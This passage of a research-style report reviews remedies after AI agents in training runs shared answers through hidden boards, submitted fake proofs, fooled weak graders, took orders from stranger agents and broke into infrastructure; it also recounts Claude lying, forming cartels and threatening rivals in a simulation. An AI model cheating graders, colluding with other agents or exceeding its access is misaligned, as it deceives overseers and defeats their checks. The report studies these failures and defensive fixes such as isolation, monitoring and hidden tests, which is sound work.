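A smaller reasoning budget might also help. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the July board. But it had set large budgets to find out the most the agents could do, and smaller ones would hide some of their ability.

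### Rewarding agents for stopping (adopted by OpenAI)

Telling an agent in its prompt that it can report a broken task doesn't change which behavior training reinforces. If reporting a broken task earns the same zero reward as failing, training gives the agent no reason to report it. OpenAI said in August that it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent finished and reward it for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

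The size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose a pass earns 1, a correct report earns s and a mistaken report earns nothing. After a long attempt, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the task is broken. If the task isn't broken, the agent has a 20% chance of solving it. Its options are worth:

- keep working honestly: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- report the task as broken: 0.5 × s
- try a cheat that gets past the scorer 30% of the time: 0.3

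Reporting beats cheating only if the reward for reporting, s, is above 0.6, but it beats honest work once s exceeds 0.2. A reward large enough to make reporting better than cheating therefore also trains the agent to give up on tasks it might have solved. A better scorer would ease the problem. If it accepted the cheat only 5% of the time, honest work would already be worth more than cheating, and s could be small.

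Grading also requires knowing whether the task was really broken. Developers can include deliberately broken tasks, as Zhong and colleagues did, but agents may then learn to recognise deliberate faults and still miss accidental ones.

This remedy suits the May and July boards, where agents looked for help after getting stuck. It would have done little on the German wiki, where the questions had answers but the agents were short of time.

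### Removing places where separate runs can write (adopted by OpenAI)

Isolating runs from each other is the most direct remedy for answer sharing, because it leaves agents no way to pass answers between runs. Besides withdrawing the shared login to its package server, OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk runs can still reach. It is also putting two independent layers of network control around those runs, so that they stay contained if one layer fails.

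High-risk runs can now reach the internet only through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Such a store, called a cache, saves time, but it can also connect runs if one run's requests change what another receives. A developer can avoid that by giving each run its own read-only copy and discarding it afterwards, though this takes more storage and makes runs slower to start. The developer can easily test the separation by planting a marked file in one run and searching for it from another.

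Closing one known gap isn't enough. OpenAI's agents had a new board running within three days of the rebuild, so the company now requires automated monitoring of chains of thought in all training and evaluation where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Monitoring may still be too slow for a short batch of runs. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's alert. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. The agents at Google DeepMind used up their remaining problems in 27 minutes.

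OpenAI reports that the new controls also required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Some of its projects had not yet been upgraded in late August.

### Checking work before other agents see it (partly tested)

A system with a shared library can check work before publishing it, or publish first and correct the record later. Vaid's experiments suggest that later corrections work poorly. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater lowered this only to 68%.

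Rejecting cheats early did not fully prevent further cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) cheated. Agents can learn a method from a visible cheat even if the system rejects it, though accepting it would also signal that the method is allowed.

The obvious next step is to hide rejected work from agents. Vaid hasn't tested this, but it looks promising because just 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work.

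Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests can miss a cheat if they don't reuse the inputs from the visible tests. For example, if a visible test wrongly treats 7 as not prime, an agent could pass it by writing a correct program with one exception that gives the wrong answer for 7. That program would also pass hidden tests that try only 11 and 12. To catch the cheat, a hidden test has to try 7 again with the right answer.

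Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test from the agents reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and kept them from editing the tests, though they could still write code that made exceptions for particular inputs.

The DeepMind agents produced a genuine proof every 92 seconds on average, so if a person needed ten minutes to check each one thoroughly, keeping up would take seven people. Automatically comparing the proved statement with the original would be much faster, but that kind of comparison isn't possible for most kinds of work.

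If a cheat is accepted, replacing the agents that saw it may help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

None of this stops agents from sharing correct answers, which would pass any check of whether the work is right.

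### Ending the lock on solved problems (only proposed)

The lock on solved problems pushed some of the DeepMind agents towards cheating. Letting every agent earn credit for its own valid proof would remove that pressure.

But the lock also prevented a simpler kind of cheating. Accepted proofs went straight into the shared library, so without the lock, any agent could have copied a proof from it and resubmitted it for credit. A designer who removes the lock would also have to hide each problem's proofs from agents still working on that problem. This would make the library less useful, though agents could still learn from proofs of problems they had finished.

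Removing the lock also uses more computation, because many agents may solve the same easy problem while the hard ones are left for later. A milder change would make the first claim provisional and reopen the problem if a later check rejects the proof. Honest agents would then have a reason to keep working and to report fake proofs. This works only if the check comes soon enough, because an agent that has already quit gains nothing when a problem reopens.

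The evidence for either change comes from the notes of a few agents in one run.

### Dividing a team's reward differently (tested on small models)

When agents work as a team, the developer has to decide how much of the reward each one gets. In a Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park tested whether that choice affects how much a team learns to get high scores from a weak grader instead of solving its task.

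Teams of three agents, each a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, discussed short programming problems and submitted code. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters, the monitor, read the discussion and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1, which served as the reward. It never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked. Park compared three ways of dividing the reward:

- Each agent receives the whole team's score.
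- The monitor grades each agent separately.
- Each agent receives only the difference it made. The system replaces that agent's contribution with a new sample, leaves the others' alone and has the monitor score the result again. If the team's score drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the agent earns 0.1.

The last method is called counterfactual credit. After training, Park tested the teams on 50 new problems.

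| Reward | Monitor's average score | Share of programs that worked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Whole team's score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Separate grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The monitor gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, not much less than the 0.73 it gave working ones, and it sometimes praised the team's discussion when the code failed every test. Counterfactual credit made its scores most accurate.

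These results come from five training runs for each method. The gap between counterfactual credit and the shared score is about two and a half standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. The gap between counterfactual credit and a single agent is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the experiment doesn't establish that a team trained with counterfactual credit is harder to corrupt than one agent. Park tested only one pair of small models on one kind of task. Counterfactual credit also requires the monitor to run an extra evaluation for each agent in every attempt.

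The experiment also measured how well agents fooled a grader, not how often they copied. Whether counterfactual credit would discourage answer sharing depends on how the developer calculates it. Suppose again that only one of five agents can solve its task, and that its post lets two others pass. If every agent receives the sum of the team's rewards, posting raises the poster's reward from 1 to 3. If the developer calculates credit by replacing the poster's own work but keeping the other agents' submissions, the poster's credit is 1 whether it posts or not. If the developer instead reruns the other agents without the post, posting raises the poster's credit to 3, which again rewards sharing.

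Under either calculation, an agent that reads the answer still gets credit for passing, so agents still have a reason to look for answers even if dividing the reward differently removes a reason to post them.

Anderson expects that rewarding individual contributions will also encourage agents to take credit for others' work, or to obscure their own so that no other agent can claim it. He thinks adding another model to grade for such behaviour may not help, because agents have reason to learn subtler versions of it as long as it earns a high reward. Park found little free-riding, but the models were small and trained only briefly.

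### Teaching agents to distrust each other (adopted by OpenAI)

OpenAI concluded from the July attack that its agents weren't careful enough about whom they worked with. It is building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others that teach them to keep to their original task when they come across persuasive peers or exposed passwords.

Training agents to refuse orders from strangers should help most with the kind of organising seen on the July board, where agents took assignments from a stranger and one overcame its doubts because another had written "GO". It may do less about answer sharing, because an agent can refuse all such orders and still read the answers strangers post. Training also has to allow legitimate teamwork, in which a subagent should follow the agent in charge.

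Training agents to distrust other agents can go too far. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A less drastic measure is to run the models with the instructions and software that customers get. In preliminary tests on ExploitGym after the attack, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and agent software could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result concerns break-ins, not the exchange of answers. OpenAI had left these protections out because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

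### Isolation or open channels

OpenAI has mainly responded by separating its agents more strictly. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue for nearly the opposite approach, letting agents communicate where people and other agents can see what they do.

The best argument for isolating agents from each other is that it keeps their scores independent and stops a loophole from spreading between them. It also works on agents that are willing to copy, because it leaves them nothing to copy from.

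The best argument for open channels is that people can inspect them, whereas agents without them may build hidden ones. The Next Web reports that the DeepMind researchers draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. The researchers consider a shared library such a resource and think its users need rules they helped make and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Clark quotes their call for "explicit, transparent, and auditable" means of communication. The proposal would give agents that object to cheating the powers they lacked in the experiment.

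In a library of proofs, this might mean hiding a proof after the first complaint until someone checks it, removing the author's credit if the proof is confirmed to be fake, and banning the author from publishing after a second fake. The system would have to assign each agent a fixed identity so that it couldn't escape a penalty by changing its name. It would also have to penalize false complaints, because in a race like DeepMind's, an agent could otherwise gain time by reporting a rival's genuine proof.

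Vaid's experiments give this proposal some support, but suggest that the timing of warnings matters. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In these cases, the system hadn't marked the cheat as accepted. In an experiment that tested the same warning in both situations, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unmarked, and 82% when it was marked as accepted. Whistleblowers therefore need to be heard before the system approves the work, or to have the power to reverse its decision quickly.

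The claim that isolation drives agents to build hidden channels is less certain, because OpenAI traces its agents' habit to training that allowed communication. Open channels could therefore make the problem worse in runs that are supposed to be separate. An experiment could give only some agents a monitored board, then count how often each group tries to communicate elsewhere.

Whether to isolate agents or let them communicate depends mostly on what the developer wants from them. A developer who wants to measure what one model can do, or to reward each run for its own work, needs isolation, because shared answers spoil the result even when they are correct and the sharing is fully visible. A company that wants a team of agents to write software or search for proofs cares about the joint product and would lose much of the benefit by separating them, so open channels with checks and penalties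 make more sense there.

Agents that are isolated from each other can still report problems to the people running the test. Gomez's reporting tool lets an agent say that a task is broken without letting it talk to other agents. It would have given the agent with the missing protein file a better place to leave its note. Someone has to read the reports while the runs are still going, which nobody did at DeepMind.
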